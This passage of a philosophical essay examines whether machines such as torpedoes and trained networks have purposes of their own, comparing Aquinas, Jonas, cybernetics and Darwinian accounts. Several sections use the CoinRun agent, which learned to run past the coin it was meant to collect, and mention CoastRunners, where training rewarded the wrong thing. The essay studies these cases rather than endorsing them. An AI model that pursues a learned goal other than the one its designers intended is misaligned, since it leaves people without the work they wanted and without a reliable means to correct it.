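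The tests also used tasks with clear correct answers, where the researchers believed that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They say that bias could come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing, as it did in the simple case of CoastRunners. Bias and variance need different remedies. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance in the expected proportion but left bias unchanged, so it would not help the CoinRun agent, which heads right on every attempt. Averaging is also often impossible when an agent acts in the world, because many actions cannot be undone.

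## Whether a machine's purpose belongs to the machine

Developers can predict what a system will do without deciding whether its goal is really its own. Rosenblueth and colleagues took a side when they called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful". A Thomist would call its purpose extrinsic, since it was the navy that wanted a ship sunk. Nahas recalls an objection of Taylor's that shows how much the two uses of "intrinsic" differ. If a cheat adds a weight to a roulette wheel so that it tends to stop at one number, the wheel acquires an intrinsic purpose by the 1943 definition, but we would normally say that the purpose was the cheat's.

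Thomists deny that the torpedo has a purpose of its own because of Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. They have other complaints about cybernetics, and Laracy criticises its theory of knowledge as well as its metaphysics.

### What an artefact lacks

Aquinas, in his *Commentary on the Physics*, adopts Aristotle's definition of a nature as a principle of motion and rest that belongs to a thing primarily and in its own right. "Motion" here includes growth and changes of quality as well as changes of place. Animals, plants and the elements have such a principle. A bed or a coat has none, except through its materials. In *The Principles of Natural Science*, the part of the commentary on Aristotle's second book, he gives the example of a knife, which falls because it is iron and not because it is a knife.

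Aristotle took a similar example from the sophist Antiphon. If someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sprouted, it would grow into wood, not another bed. Antiphon concluded that a thing's real nature is always its material. Aquinas rejects this for living things, since human beings do come from human beings, but he accepts it for artefacts. The form of a bed is only how some wood happens to be arranged, while the form of a tree makes it the kind of thing it is.

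For Aquinas, a thing can have a principle of motion in itself without moving itself. He thinks a stone does not move itself downwards, because whatever produced the stone gave it the heaviness from which its fall follows. Nor does water heat itself. Both changes are still natural, because stones and water have a natural capacity to undergo them. So the fact that a torpedo moves itself, with its own motor and steering gear, does not settle whether it has a nature.

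The principle must also belong to the thing as such. When a doctor cures himself, the cause of the cure is inside the patient, but only because the patient happens to know medicine. Aquinas says all artefacts are like this doctor, because none contains in its own right the principle of its making.

The torpedo is a harder case than the knife. A knife falls because it is made of iron, but a torpedo turns towards a ship because it is a torpedo, since a sheet of steel would not turn. A Thomist can reply that the natures of the materials fully explain the turn. Current flows through copper and water presses on the rudder, as their natures require, and the engineer has only arranged these effects so that together they turn the torpedo. But a critic can say much the same about a cat, since its molecules also act only according to their natures.

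The Thomist therefore needs to show that a cat is a single thing in a way that a torpedo is not. There is some evidence for this. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, whom Nahas discusses, held that organisms construct, conserve, regulate and repair themselves as no known machine does. A cat makes its own parts out of its food, whereas a torpedo's parts are made in a factory and would be the same if they were never assembled. These differences are real, but they concern how a thing comes to exist and stays intact. The Thomist still needs a further argument to show that only a thing that makes and maintains itself can have a purpose of its own.

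### The timbers and the clock

Aquinas himself makes nature and art harder to distinguish. In the fourteenth lecture of *The Principles of Natural Science*, he returns to the harpist who plays without deliberating, and infers that nature differs from art only in being inside the thing. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would become a ship by nature. He concludes that nature is a kind of art that God has placed in things, as if a shipbuilder could give timbers the power to form themselves into a ship.

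If such timbers existed, forming a ship would be their own natural end, even though the shipbuilder had given it to them. So to show that a torpedo's purpose is extrinsic, a Thomist has to show that its engineers didn't give it the right kind of internal principle, not just that they gave it a purpose. This is fairly easy for an ordinary torpedo, because the engineers put it together themselves. A torpedo that resembled the timbers would be a heap of parts that assembled itself. Aquinas also thinks that no human shipbuilder can make such timbers.

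Plant breeding perhaps comes closest to giving something a purpose of its own. A breeder crosses two kinds of wheat to get a shorter stalk, and each new plant then grows short by its own nature. The Thomist can answer that the breeder has only redirected an existing nature. Still, the example shows that a living thing's intrinsic tendency can also be what a person wanted.

The passage about clocks comes from the *Summa Theologiae*, in New Advent's *Question 13. Choice*. Aquinas considers whether animals can choose, and one of the objections he answers concerns a hound following a stag. The hound reaches a point where the stag could have taken any of three roads. It sniffs at the first two, finds no scent, and takes the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned that the stag must have gone that way because it took neither of the others.

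Aquinas replies that the power of a mover shows in whatever it moves. An arrow flies straight to the target as though it could direct itself, because the archer has reason. Aquinas says the same of clocks and all the engines that people put together. He thinks natural things are related to God's art as artefacts are related to human art, so the hound's apparent logic comes from God, who gave it a natural inclination to act in an orderly way. As evidence that the hound does not reason, he points out that all animals of one kind behave alike. In the commentary he observes that every swallow builds the same nest, while human builders vary the form of a house because they can judge it.

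Aquinas's comparison of a hound to a clock is a useful warning that a self-steering machine may behave cleverly without understanding or choosing anything, because the intelligence may be its maker's. But if the clock's end is extrinsic because someone else's reason produced its order, the hound's end would seem to be extrinsic for the same reason, even though Aquinas thinks that hounds have natures.

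Nahas takes from Roger White and colleagues a distinction between two kinds of analogy. Some infer that two things share a further feature because they already share several, while others compare two relations. Gloves are to hands as socks are to feet, so we can infer that gloves warm hands, but not that a glove is a sort of sock. Aquinas is comparing relations. Clocks depend on human reason as hounds depend on God's, but it does not follow that hounds have their ends in the way that clocks do. The difference is that God works by giving things principles of their own, as if a shipbuilder could give timbers the power to form themselves into a ship.

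Neither passage fits a trained network well. A clockmaker understands the order he puts into a clock, but the people who train a network choose its data and reward and usually cannot explain in detail how the result works. Much of the order in a language model presumably comes from the people who wrote its training text, but no single mind held that order beforehand. Aquinas's test, which treats varied behaviour as a sign of reasoning, also fails here. A language model will often answer the same request in different ways, but developers usually get this variety by adding randomness to its choice of words, and random variation is not evidence of reasoning.

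### Jonas on serving a purpose and having one

In 1953 the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas reached a conclusion close to the Thomist's without relying on God or on Aristotle's physics. He accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A hammer serves the carpenter's purpose, and Jonas thought that adding feedback to the hammer would not make that purpose its own.

Feedback connects a device's sensors to its movements. Jonas argued that an animal also has wants, which give it a reason to act on what it senses. A hungry cat may chase a mouse that a well-fed cat ignores. Such wants depend on needs, and an organism has needs because it survives only by constantly taking in and expelling matter. The results of its activity matter to it because some preserve it and others destroy it. A feedback device does not have to do anything to continue existing, and a torpedo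 on a shelf is still a torpedo. For Jonas, nothing can matter to such a device, so any purpose it serves must belong to someone else.

He applied this to the patient with purpose tremor. According to Nahas, Jonas thought that cybernetics could not make sense of failing to reach a goal. The patient fails because he wants to drink and can't. A badly damped machine may swing in the same way, but only the people who wanted it to hit the light are disappointed. A cybernetician can measure the remaining error, but Jonas's point is that the size of an error does not make it a misfortune for the thing that has it.

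Jonas gives a good account of what seems to be missing from a torpedo. His weakest step is the inference that things matter to whatever must act in order to exist. A candle flame lasts only as long as it draws in wax and oxygen, but nothing matters to a flame. Jonas could reply that a flame does nothing to find its fuel, whereas even a bacterium swims towards sugar. That seems right, but then his argument also relies on regulated behaviour, which is what cyberneticians study.

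Jonas's claim that an organism has to stay active to survive is also not quite true. Botanists have grown a date palm from a seed about 2,000 years old that had been almost inactive for nearly all of that time.

In later work Jonas relied more on inner experience. He held that there is no purpose without inwardness, and that a disembodied observer would miss the real meaning of metabolism because "life can be known only by life". This makes his position harder to refute and to apply. We know our own inwardness directly and readily attribute it to a dog, but we can judge a bacterium or a machine only by its behaviour and structure, and Jonas does not think that behaviour is enough.

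### Replies for the cybernetician

The most direct reply to Jonas is to build a machine with needs. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, which he called tortoises, that returned to a hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. Jonas could answer that a tortoise with a flat battery still exists and will work again once someone charges it. An engineer might then build a robot that has to act to go on existing, because its parts dissolve unless it keeps finding materials to repair them. Many people would still doubt that anything mattered to this robot. If they are right, needing to act to survive is not enough to show that things matter to organisms either.

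Another reply can draw on Rosenblueth and colleagues. They accept that organisms and machines differ deeply in structure, since organisms are mainly colloids, with large protein molecules, while machines are mostly metal. But they report no qualitative difference so far that would require a separate method of study, and they think engineers may one day copy a mammal's structure as well as its behaviour. "The ultimate model of a cat is of course another cat", they write, whether it is born of a cat or made in a laboratory.

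A synthetic cat would need to eat, so by Jonas's argument things would matter to it. A thing can therefore have purposes of its own even if someone made it, contrary to the view that whatever people make can have only extrinsic ends. A Thomist can agree, because a chemist who produced a true cat would have produced a natural thing, whatever the chemist wanted it for. But the example gives little reason to think a torpedo has purposes of its own, because a torpedo is not much like a cat.

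A cybernetician could also accept Jonas's distinction but redescribe it as a difference between two kinds of machine. In 1972 the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined a living thing as a machine that produces itself, whereas other machines produce something else. A living thing regulates its own unity roughly as a thermostat regulates temperature. But Maturana and Varela did not think they needed the notion of purpose to describe either kind of machine, so anyone who uses their account to explain why organisms have purposes must add something to it.

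The best reply to Jonas is probably that he has changed the subject. In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener insisted that one should be able to recognise purpose "from the nature of the act", without speculating about the nature of the thing that acts. They could grant that nothing matters to a torpedo and still say that it steers towards ships, which is all they had claimed. But then they should give up the word "intrinsically", or at least warn the reader that they do not mean by it what Aristotle or Jonas would.

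### Modelling organisms on artefacts

Nahas thinks this confusion runs through much of twentieth-century theory. Aristotle and Kant both compared organisms with artefacts but also insisted that they differ. Both have an intricate order that matter would be unlikely to form unaided, but only an organism grows, repairs itself and reproduces by its own activity. Kant added that each part of an organism is both a means and an end for the others.

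Intrinsic purpose had been what set organisms apart from machines, but cyberneticians and biologists came to treat it as something that cats share with torpedoes. Nahas calls this the "artifact model", after a phrase of the philosopher Michael Ruse. He thinks Mayr made the same move, so that "intrinsic" came to mean little more than that the cause is physically inside the organism. A torpedo's guidance system is inside the torpedo too, so we can't tell whose purpose it is from the fact that it is intrinsic in this weak sense.

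Nahas argues that we need to understand agents before we can understand artefacts, rather than the reverse, because saying what an artefact is for means saying how it contributes to some agent's goal. Canguilhem made a historical version of this argument in a 1947 lecture. He argued that early machines such as pulleys were plainly extensions of the people who worked them. Once machines carried their own supply of energy, people could forget this and start to explain the body's organs in terms of machines, which were themselves a kind of artificial organ.

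One can also argue that "machine" already means something that somebody designed for a purpose. A complete physical description of a clock would cover how its hands turn and how its gears wear down, but not which of these the clock is for or whether it is broken. Anyone who explains purpose by saying that organisms are machines therefore assumes what they set out to explain.

This is a fair objection to some uses of the word, and it resembles the problem with Mayr's loaded die. But a cybernetician can speak of "mechanisms" instead. Suppose lightning struck a scrapyard and by chance produced an exact copy of a torpedo. On this definition the copy would not be a machine, and it would serve nobody's purpose, but it would still steer towards ships. So the argument shows that we need to mention somebody's purpose to say what a machine is for, but not that we need to mention one to explain how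 the copy steers.

In 1918, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already proposed a stricter test of purpose, which requires a creature to be able to learn as well as regulate itself. When an animal tries one thing after another until something works, Perry distinguished the particular actions it tries from a higher propensity, which keeps it trying and determines what counts as success. He thought we could call the actions means to an end only when both levels are present. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines what counts as success, so the purpose seems to belong to the policy together with its training, both by Perry's test and by Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. A language-model agent that runs a program, sees it fail and tries a different repair comes closer to having both levels itself.

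### An end that nobody chose

So far, the machine's purpose could always have come from a maker or user. The CoinRun agent is different, because its designers wanted it to get the coin, but it learned to run past the coin to the end of the level.

A Thomist might still say that the agent's end is borrowed, because all of its direction came from the reward, levels and training method that people chose. This view keeps responsibility with people and avoids supposing that a large set of numbers wants anything. It also works well for goals that users give in words, such as making money for a hedge fund. But an agent can borrow an end only from someone who has it. Nobody wanted an agent that runs past coins, just as an archer whose arrow is blown into a tree did not intend to hit the tree.

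The agent's behaviour may have no end, like the arrow's hitting the tree, but in *The Principles of Natural Science* Aquinas again takes regularity as a sign that something happens for an end and not by chance. If a visitor takes a bath in a place where he had not come to bathe, we put this down to fortune, but we would stop doing so if it happened every time. The agent ran to the end of the level again and again, so by Aquinas's rule it did so for an end. The rule seems too strong, because a rifle with a bent barrel may miss to the left every time, and nobody thinks it is aiming there.

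The comparison with the rifle suggests treating the agent as a defective instrument. Its behaviour would then be a mistake like that of a doctor who prescribes the wrong drink, one of the failures that Aquinas takes as evidence of an end. Running past the coin would be a failure because of what the designers wanted, and the obvious response would be to retrain the agent. Canguilhem would add that it is a failure only by their standards. He thought that "there is no machine monster" and that the distinction between normal and pathological applied only to living things.

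A defect usually makes an instrument worse at what it does, as a blunt saw cuts badly, but the agent was as skilful as before. Aquinas traces monstrous births to the corruption of some natural principle, such as the seed, but nothing comparable went wrong in the agent's training, where the reward was correct and the algorithm worked. The doctor's mistake is a closer parallel. The wrong medicine may be a good medicine with an effect of its own, and knowing only that it was a mistake does not help the patient much.

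The agent's behaviour seems better explained by saying that training gave it a real but derived tendency. Barnes finds this combination in Aquinas's account of nature. The agent's tendency to move right would come from its training but belong to the agent, since it is in the network and continues to operate whatever the designers now want. This explains why the agent remained skilful after the coin moved and why it went the wrong way.

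A Thomist who accepts this has to explain how an artefact can have a tendency that does not come from the natures of its materials. He might compare the artefact to hot water. In Aquinas's physics, water is not hot by nature, but once a fire has heated it, it warms whatever touches it. A thing can thus act through a quality it has acquired. The comparison is imperfect, because water cools when left alone and a network keeps its settings, but it shows that the idea is not foreign to Aquinas.

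The Fifth Way's premise that things without knowledge need a director raises a more serious difficulty. If the agent has no knowledge, it needs a director by this premise, yet no human directed it to the definite result it reliably tends toward. The Thomist can reply that moving right achieves nothing good and so falls outside the argument, or that God directs the agent through the natures of everything involved in making it. But the second reply leaves the archer of little help as an illustration, because the humans in the archer's place were aiming at something else.

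Non-Thomists can accept derived tendencies with fewer metaphysical commitments, but they can also conclude less from them. Salt has a tendency to dissolve, and the bent rifle has a tendency to shoot left. The agent's tendency is more impressive because the agent gets round obstacles, but that does not show that it has a purpose in the way a person does. Jonas would say that it has none, since reaching the end of the level makes no difference to the agent.

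A derived tendency can also be a defect. A cart horse that bolts for its stable is pursuing an end of its own and is also a bad cart horse. This description seems roughly to fit the CoinRun agent, except that the horse's end is good for the horse.

Whether a purpose belongs to a machine or to someone else may affect whom we should blame for an accident and whether we could wrong the machine by switching it off, but it does not affect where the machine goes. An archer might shoot an arrow for his own reasons, on a king's orders, or by letting go of the string too soon. If the bow, the angle and the wind are the same, the arrow will follow the same path, and anyone standing in the way has the same reason to move. If the arrow could steer itself, that person would also need to know what it responds to and whether the archer can still call it back. A Thomist and a cybernetician could agree on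 both answers without agreeing on whose aim it was.

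## Whether Thomists must deny the mechanistic accounts

Thomists who object to cybernetics, or to Mayr, may have any of three claims in mind.

1. Feedback and programs describe how purposive behaviour comes about.
2. They are all there is to purpose.
3. A machine that satisfies them has a goal in the sense in which an organism has one.

One can accept the first claim and reject the other two. Rosenblueth and colleagues make the first claim, and their phrase "intrinsically purposeful" suggests the third. They never assert the second, because they set final causes aside. Mayr makes the first claim about organisms and comes close to the third when he compares animals with programmed computers.

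### How something happens and what it is for

In his commentary on the *Physics*, Aquinas considers two answers to why someone is fighting. One is that there was a theft, and the other is that he wants to rule. Both can be true, because the first is about what provoked him and the second is about what he hopes to gain. Explanations compete only when they answer the same question, as when one witness says a theft started the fight and another says an insult did.

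Democritus explained the shapes of teeth by their materials and the forces that form them, and denied that teeth are shaped for anything. As Terra (2017) points out in *Tomás de Aquino e o problema aristotélico da chuva, do trigo*, Aristotle accepted this explanation of how teeth form and rejected only the denial. A Thomist can likewise accept the feedback account of how the kidneys and muscles keep the water in an animal's blood steady, and add that they do so for the sake of the animal. In *Finality and Intelligibility in Biological Evolution*, the Dominican philosopher Moreno (1990) says that the efficient cause carries out the action, while the final cause is the reason the agent acts. He thinks biologists are mistaken when they suppose that ends would do away with ordinary causes.

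Final and efficient causes are compatible only if the end doesn't also act as an efficient cause. If a warbler's end made it turn left when its nerves and muscles would have taken it right, physiologists could never fully explain its flight. Driesch's entelechy was a cause of this kind. Aquinas doesn't need one for acorns or swallows, because he thinks they reach their ends through their natural powers.

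Human choice is an exception. Aquinas thought that understanding is not the work of any bodily organ and that the will chooses freely among the goods the understanding presents. If he was right, no description of parts and signals could fully explain why someone decided to have a drink, though feedback could still explain how she gets the glass to her mouth.

The psychiatrist and Catholic philosopher Rudolf Allers took roughly this position when he reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* for the Dominican journal *The Thomist*. Allers (1949) was struck by the similarities between machines and organisms. Physiologists of the previous generation had called the body a badly built machine because it wastes more energy than a diesel engine, and few of them had wondered how it keeps working in such varied conditions. Allers was also impressed by a story about a device that would let blind people read by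 turning print into sound. Someone who studied the brain saw its wiring diagram and asked whether it showed the visual cortex.

Allers nevertheless denied that such discoveries reduce life or thought to mechanism, though he thought they add much to our knowledge of the physical conditions of both. He said the case would be different if a machine could invent a brain, or could produce offspring and educate them. These are odd tests, since a cat can raise kittens without inventing anything. He ended by saying that people choose their behaviour freely and that "no machine will ever be" a free agent. He gave no argument for this prediction. Even if it is true, it doesn't distinguish torpedoes from warblers, because Aquinas doesn't think warblers are free either.

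Some Catholic writers were even more welcoming. *Go to the Engineer* (Toole, 1965), published in *New Blackfriars*, another Dominican journal, recommended feedback to managers. Toole said they should predict what an action will do, find out what it did, measure the difference and report it in a form that others can act on. He warned that corrections can be too violent or too late, as in a badly designed machine. Toole went further than Allers and thought that, in principle, people reach decisions much as self-controlling machines do, but added that we cannot treat people like machines.

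Thomist principles therefore allow the first claim, except as a complete account of human choice.

### Whether the parts of a loop have ends

The second claim is harder for a Thomist to accept. The torpedo turns back by K times its error. K is fixed only because the same sound always produces the same current in the homing device, and the same current always turns the rudder by the same amount. According to the argument from determinate effects, anything that reliably produces a definite effect tends towards that effect as its end. A mechanist who explains the torpedo's goal by its parts therefore relies on many smaller tendencies in those parts.

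One could try to explain the smaller tendencies by feedback as well. The amplifier may contain a circuit that keeps its output steady, but the parts of that circuit have tendencies of their own. Eventually we reach something like the tendency of electrons to repel one another, and nobody thinks an electron contains a feedback loop. So if there is direction at this level, feedback cannot be the source of all direction in nature.

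The argument does not show that the torpedo's goal is anything more than an arrangement of its parts, since the copper in it has no tendency towards ships. Thomists can accept that, apart from the natures of its materials, feedback is all there is to purpose inside the torpedo, and attribute the rest of its purpose to the navy. But they must deny that feedback is all there is to purpose in nature as a whole.

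Thomists therefore find ends even in the processes that Mayr called teleomatic. Hot iron tends to cool to the temperature of its surroundings, and some present-day Aristotelians give such tendencies as examples of teleology without life. Aquinas went further and held that rain serves an end, which is to keep up the cycle in which things come to be and pass away. Aristotle's opponent had said that rain does not fall to make the corn grow. Aquinas thought this was a badly chosen example, because it connects a universal cause with one particular effect. He also observed that rain helps crops far more often than it ruins them. But methane rain falls on Saturn's moon Titan, where as far as anyone knows there is no life for it to help.

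In *Teleology: A Shopper's Guide* (2010), the contemporary Thomist Edward Feser distinguishes five levels of nature at which there might be ends, the lowest being basic causal regularities. According to *Feser on teleology* (2014), a blog post about this scheme, ends at the lowest level involve only a bare "pointing to" an effect, without thought, consciousness, life or even complexity. The post also raises the question of whether one concept can cover everything from this to human planning. That doubt is reasonable, and it affects what the dispute is about. A mechanist who says that feedback is all there is to purpose is probably thinking of torpedoes and cats. If a Thomist replies that electrons have ends too, that is a claim about causation, which the mechanist could accept without changing his account of cats.

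### Optimal designs

Thomists have a more direct reply if biologists already explain organisms by their ends. Tkacz argues in *Thomistic Reflections on Teleology and Contemporary Biological Research* (2013) that biologists do this whenever they ask what design would be best for an organism and then check whether the organism has it.

His main example is the praying mantis. In the 1960s the Canadian biologist Crawford Holling worked out, from the geometry of the mantis's foreleg, the largest prey it could hold. He reasoned that the mantis's best strategy would be to attack prey of about this size, which would give it the most energy for its effort. Observation confirmed that mantises attack prey of this size most often.

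Tkacz points out that "optimal" does not mean the same as "maximal". If babies weigh between one and ten pounds at birth, the maximal weight is ten, and we need only the scale to know it. To say that seven pounds is optimal, we have to mention something else, such as the baby's survival. So a model of an optimal design always refers to something the design is good for, and Tkacz identifies this with Aquinas's final cause.

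Tkacz considers the reply that such models are only a convenience. Biologists can rarely measure how each genetic variant affects survival, so they ask what would be best and assume that selection has produced it. He answers that if we can describe fitness only in terms of ends, it is hard to see what justifies saying that the ends aren't real. This answer has some force, but it doesn't show that the ends are anything beyond the underlying mechanisms, as his argument requires. Weather forecasters have to speak of pressure because they can't track every molecule of air, and pressure is real even though it consists entirely of what the molecules do.

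Cases where the optimum has changed are a better test. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which for millions of years was the sea. On a beach with a lit road behind it, many crawl inland and die. We can explain where they go by what was best for their ancestors, but not by what would be best for them, which is to reach the water. A Thomist can say that the sea is still the turtles' end and that they fail to reach it. That may be true, but the selected-effects account implies the same and also explains the failure. Tkacz shows that biologists need to mention ends, which Wright and Millikan would accept, but does not show that those ends are more than a history of selection.

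Tkacz also says that Mayr's distinction is exactly the one Aristotle drew between what happens by necessity and what happens for the sake of something. On this reading, a river runs to the sea by necessity, while a mantis strikes for the sake of food. But Tkacz then quotes Aquinas as saying that *every* agent acts for an end, which would include the river. The two claims can be reconciled if every process tends towards something but only some processes serve the good of an organism. Mayr's distinction would then separate two kinds of end, rather than processes that have ends from processes that don't.

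### Empedocles and Darwin

Aristotle's opponent in the argument about teeth borrowed from Empedocles, a poet and philosopher of the fifth century BC. As Aquinas retells it, the elements first combined in all sorts of ways, and some of the results were part ox and part man. Only those that happened to be fit for survival lasted. Berquist (2007), in *Finality in Nature*, remarks that people who deny final causes always attribute nature's good results to necessity and chance, as Empedocles did.

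Aquinas's commentary contains several replies.

1. Whatever happens always or usually does not happen by chance, and natural things regularly turn out well. So they happen for an end.
2. Monsters are mistakes, and only something that acts for an end can make a mistake. The same goes for ox-men, if there ever were any.
3. An animal grows from seed in a definite order, and a definite order of steps requires a definite end.
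4. If random combinations had produced animals, there should also have been plants that were half olive and half vine, which seems absurd.
5. Chance is an accidental cause, and depends on causes that are not accidental. It therefore cannot be the first cause of everything.

The first reply works well against Empedocles, who has no theory of inheritance, but not against Darwin. Aquinas assumes that a result comes about either by chance or for an end, but selection is a third possibility, because whether a new variation survives depends on whether it is useful. So a population's useful teeth are not an accident, even if nothing aimed at them. The fourth reply fails for a different reason, since Darwin's theory does not involve joining finished halves of animals or plants.

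Terra reports that Darwin thought he saw natural selection "shadowed forth" in Aristotle's passage, although Aristotle was describing a view he rejected. Ariew, in *Platonic and Aristotelian Roots of Teleological Arguments in Cosmology and Biology*, finds Aristotle's form of argument in Darwin too. This limits how far a Thomist can rely on the first claim. Even if final and efficient causes do not compete, arguments for them can, since Darwin offers a rival explanation of the match that Aristotle took as evidence of ends.

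The third and fifth replies are more relevant to a Darwinian. Selection can only work on things that already reproduce, and ordinary reproduction depends on orderly growth. A participant in a 2010 discussion on Feser's blog accordingly distinguishes how organisms came to suit their surroundings, which Darwinians claim to explain without ends, from other questions, such as how to tell normal from abnormal development. The same writer says Thomists need irreducible ends at only one level of nature, though such ends probably exist at more than one.

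How much selection presupposes is partly an empirical question. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and two colleagues put a virus's RNA into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube. After 74 transfers the RNA had lost about five-sixths of its length, because selection favored shorter strands, which take less time to copy. This happened although nothing in the tube matured or tried to survive. The strands and the enzyme needed definite chemical tendencies, so a Thomist can still find ends there, but only at Feser's lowest level.

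The French Thomist Étienne Gilson, whose *From Aristotle to Darwin and Back Again* Tkacz recommends, thought that biologists were entitled to leave final causes out of their science, but that leaving them out does not show that nature has none. He argued this without trying to find gaps in Darwin's theory. Aristotle had noticed that the parts of an organism work together for the whole, and they still do, whatever their history. Gilson considered this a matter for the philosophy of nature rather than biology. His argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that Darwin refuted final causes by doing without them, but it does not show that there are any, because Darwinians also see that the parts work together and think they can explain why.

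### Five views of ends in nature

The classification in *four approaches to teleology* (Feser, 2009) helps show who must reject which claim. At one extreme, eliminativists such as Democritus hold that there are no ends in nature. At the other, Anaxagoras and, much later, the theologian William Paley held that there are, but only because a divine mind put them there. Aristotle thought that ends belong to the natures of things and need no mind to explain them. Aquinas, on Feser's reading, takes a middle position, on which ends belong to things by nature but could not last for an instant unless God sustained them.

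The mechanistic accounts fit none of these four. Mayr and Millikan do not deny that hearts are for pumping, so they are not eliminativists, but they think a purpose consists entirely of things that have no purpose. "Reductionism" seems a fair name for this view.

| View | Source of ends in nature | Is mechanism all there is to purpose? | Does an ordinary machine have a goal as an organism does? |
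|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | There are none | There is no purpose to explain | Neither has one |
| Reductionism | Feedback, programs or selection | Yes | Yes, if it has the right structure or history |
| Paley's view | A mind outside nature | No | Yes, since a mind gives both their ends |
| Aristotle's view | The natures of things | No | No |
| Aquinas's view | Natures that God sustains | No | No |

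Paley thought of an eye as something like a watch, whose maker arranged parts that have no tendency of their own to tell the time. He would therefore have less reason than a Thomist to object when a cybernetician compares a cat with a torpedo. Suárez also comes close to denying that stones have ends of their own, but he thinks that people do.

Feser adds that for Aquinas it makes no sense to suppose eyes might not be for seeing. If eyes typically see, it can only be because seeing is in their nature, and so seeing is their end. This doesn't seem to follow, since hearts typically thump but are not for thumping. A Thomist can reply that seeing is good for the animal and thumping does nothing for it. But then, to say what an organ is for, we have to know what is good for the animal as well as what the organ typically does.

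### Machines and organisms

For ordinary machines, Thomists reject the third claim. Feser, in *Aristotle's Revenge*, imagines Tarzan making a hammock out of liana vines. The hammock is for lying on because Tarzan designed it for that, while the vines have tendencies of their own. Feser uses the example to argue that having an end is not the same as being a designed artefact. If he is right, it is a mistake to start from machines and ask whether organisms are enough like them.

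Laracy and Laracy (2021), in *Reconceiving Cybernetics in Light of Thomistic Realism*, accuse Wiener and his successors of treating an organism as externally related parts with a detector, a feedback loop and an outside observer who supplies inputs and watches the results. On this model, the purpose seems to come from the observer, and the organism has none of its own. They think this leads naturally to the later view that our minds construct the world they know.

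The first half of this criticism is stronger than the second. A feedback model of a cat does leave out whatever makes the cat a single thing, and someone who forgets this may conclude that nothing does. But one can treat cats as feedback systems and still believe that they exist independently of anyone's mind. The observer isn't an essential part of the loop, since a cat regulates its temperature whether or not anyone is observing it.

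Laracy and Laracy would keep cybernetics as a branch of engineering that imitates nature, and they mention artificial hearts and fish passages that adjust themselves to changes in a river. They accept the comparison between organisms and self-regulating machines as long as the engineer remembers that it is only a comparison. In effect, they accept the first claim and reject the other two.

Thomists can also say that a machine has a goal, though not in the way an organism does. Aquinas observes that we call both an animal and its medicine healthy. Only the animal has health, but calling the medicine healthy isn't simply a misuse of the word, because the medicine causes health in the animal. Similarly, the torpedo could have the goal of sinking ships because of its relation to people who want ships sunk. The comparison works less well for the CoinRun agent, whose goal nobody wanted.

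It is less clear that every machine must lack a goal of its own. Near the end of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that art can produce a thing with a substantial form, meaning a form that makes it a natural kind and not just an arrangement of parts. His examples include bread, as well as frogs and snakes, which people then believed they could generate artificially. Art does this by using natural powers, as a baker uses fire. So Thomists cannot rule out a machine with its own goal merely because someone made it. They would have to ask whether it is one thing with powers of its own. Present AI systems are poor candidates, partly because the same network can run on thousands of computers at once, and it is hard to say which of them, if any, would be the one thing.

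*Philosophy and Cybernetics* (Marlowe and Laracy, 2021), another of the Laracys' papers, treats some of these questions as unsettled. Marlowe and Laracy ask whether the resemblance between natural and cybernetic systems is essential, a useful model or merely an analogy. They also ask whether an AI could ever reflect on its own internal state, which they call "reflexion". When their technical editor suggested that computers already do this, they replied that a computer usually does so under the guidance of programmed algorithms, which is not true reflexion. But they admitted that the question gets harder as a system's conclusions get further from its original program. This difficulty applies to trained networks, whose conclusions are far from their original program.

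*Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on artificial intelligence, distinguishes human beings from machines by responsibility and says that, of the two, only the human being is truly a moral agent. Like Allers's remark about freedom, this does not settle whether a machine could have a goal in the more limited sense in which a warbler has one.

### Whether such a final cause explains anything

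A mechanist may object that Thomists have avoided conflict with science too easily. They accept whatever physiologists discover about the warbler, and would have accepted the opposite discoveries just as readily. If a final cause is compatible with every possible mechanism, it seems to add nothing to the explanation.

Moreno quotes a milder version of this complaint from the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who said that believers in ends used them as lazy explanations whenever they could not find an ordinary cause. Thomists can answer Simpson fairly easily, because they do not offer an end in place of a mechanism. Simpson himself thought biologists must eventually ask "what for?" about everything living things do.

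Part of the answer to the stronger complaint, about compatibility, is that claims about particular ends are *not* compatible with every mechanism. According to Robert Boyle, William Harvey said he came to think of the circulation of the blood after noticing that the valves in the veins let blood flow towards the heart but not away from it. Harvey did not believe that nature had put so many valves there without a purpose. If the valves had let blood through in both directions, he would have been wrong about what they were for. Holling would also have been wrong about the mantis if it had mostly attacked small prey.

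The example of the valves in the veins shows that ends can help explain things, but a reductionist can give the same explanations. On the selected-effects account, the valves are also for keeping blood moving towards the heart. The Thomist needs to identify something that the final cause explains and selection does not.

The general principle that every agent acts for an end remains, and it is compatible with every mechanism. A Thomist can reply that it should be. According to Barnes, Aquinas regards the final cause as the foundation of the other causes rather than one more explanation beside them, and a condition that every mechanism depends on could hardly favour one over another. The principle that every change has an efficient cause doesn't yield specific predictions either, but few physiologists would dismiss it. Feser argues that denying that causes have any inherent direction invites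 David Hume's scepticism about causation, which makes science itself hard to understand.

How good this reply is depends on whether regularities need explaining. Someone who thinks that electrons simply do repel one another will say that "electrons tend to repel one another" only repeats the fact. Molière made fun of this kind of explanation in a play where a student doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to make them sleep. The student's answer has a little content, since it implies that the opium was responsible and that the patient did not just happen to be tired. But it describes a power of the opium, which Ockham's followers would call an efficient cause.

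So the Thomist can show that a final cause is not a lazy substitute for a mechanism, and can give people who already think that powers need explaining a reason to believe in final causes. This reply does not help with prediction. The principle that every agent acts for an end would have let researchers infer that the CoinRun agent was tending towards something, but they still had to move the coin to find out whether the coin was its end.
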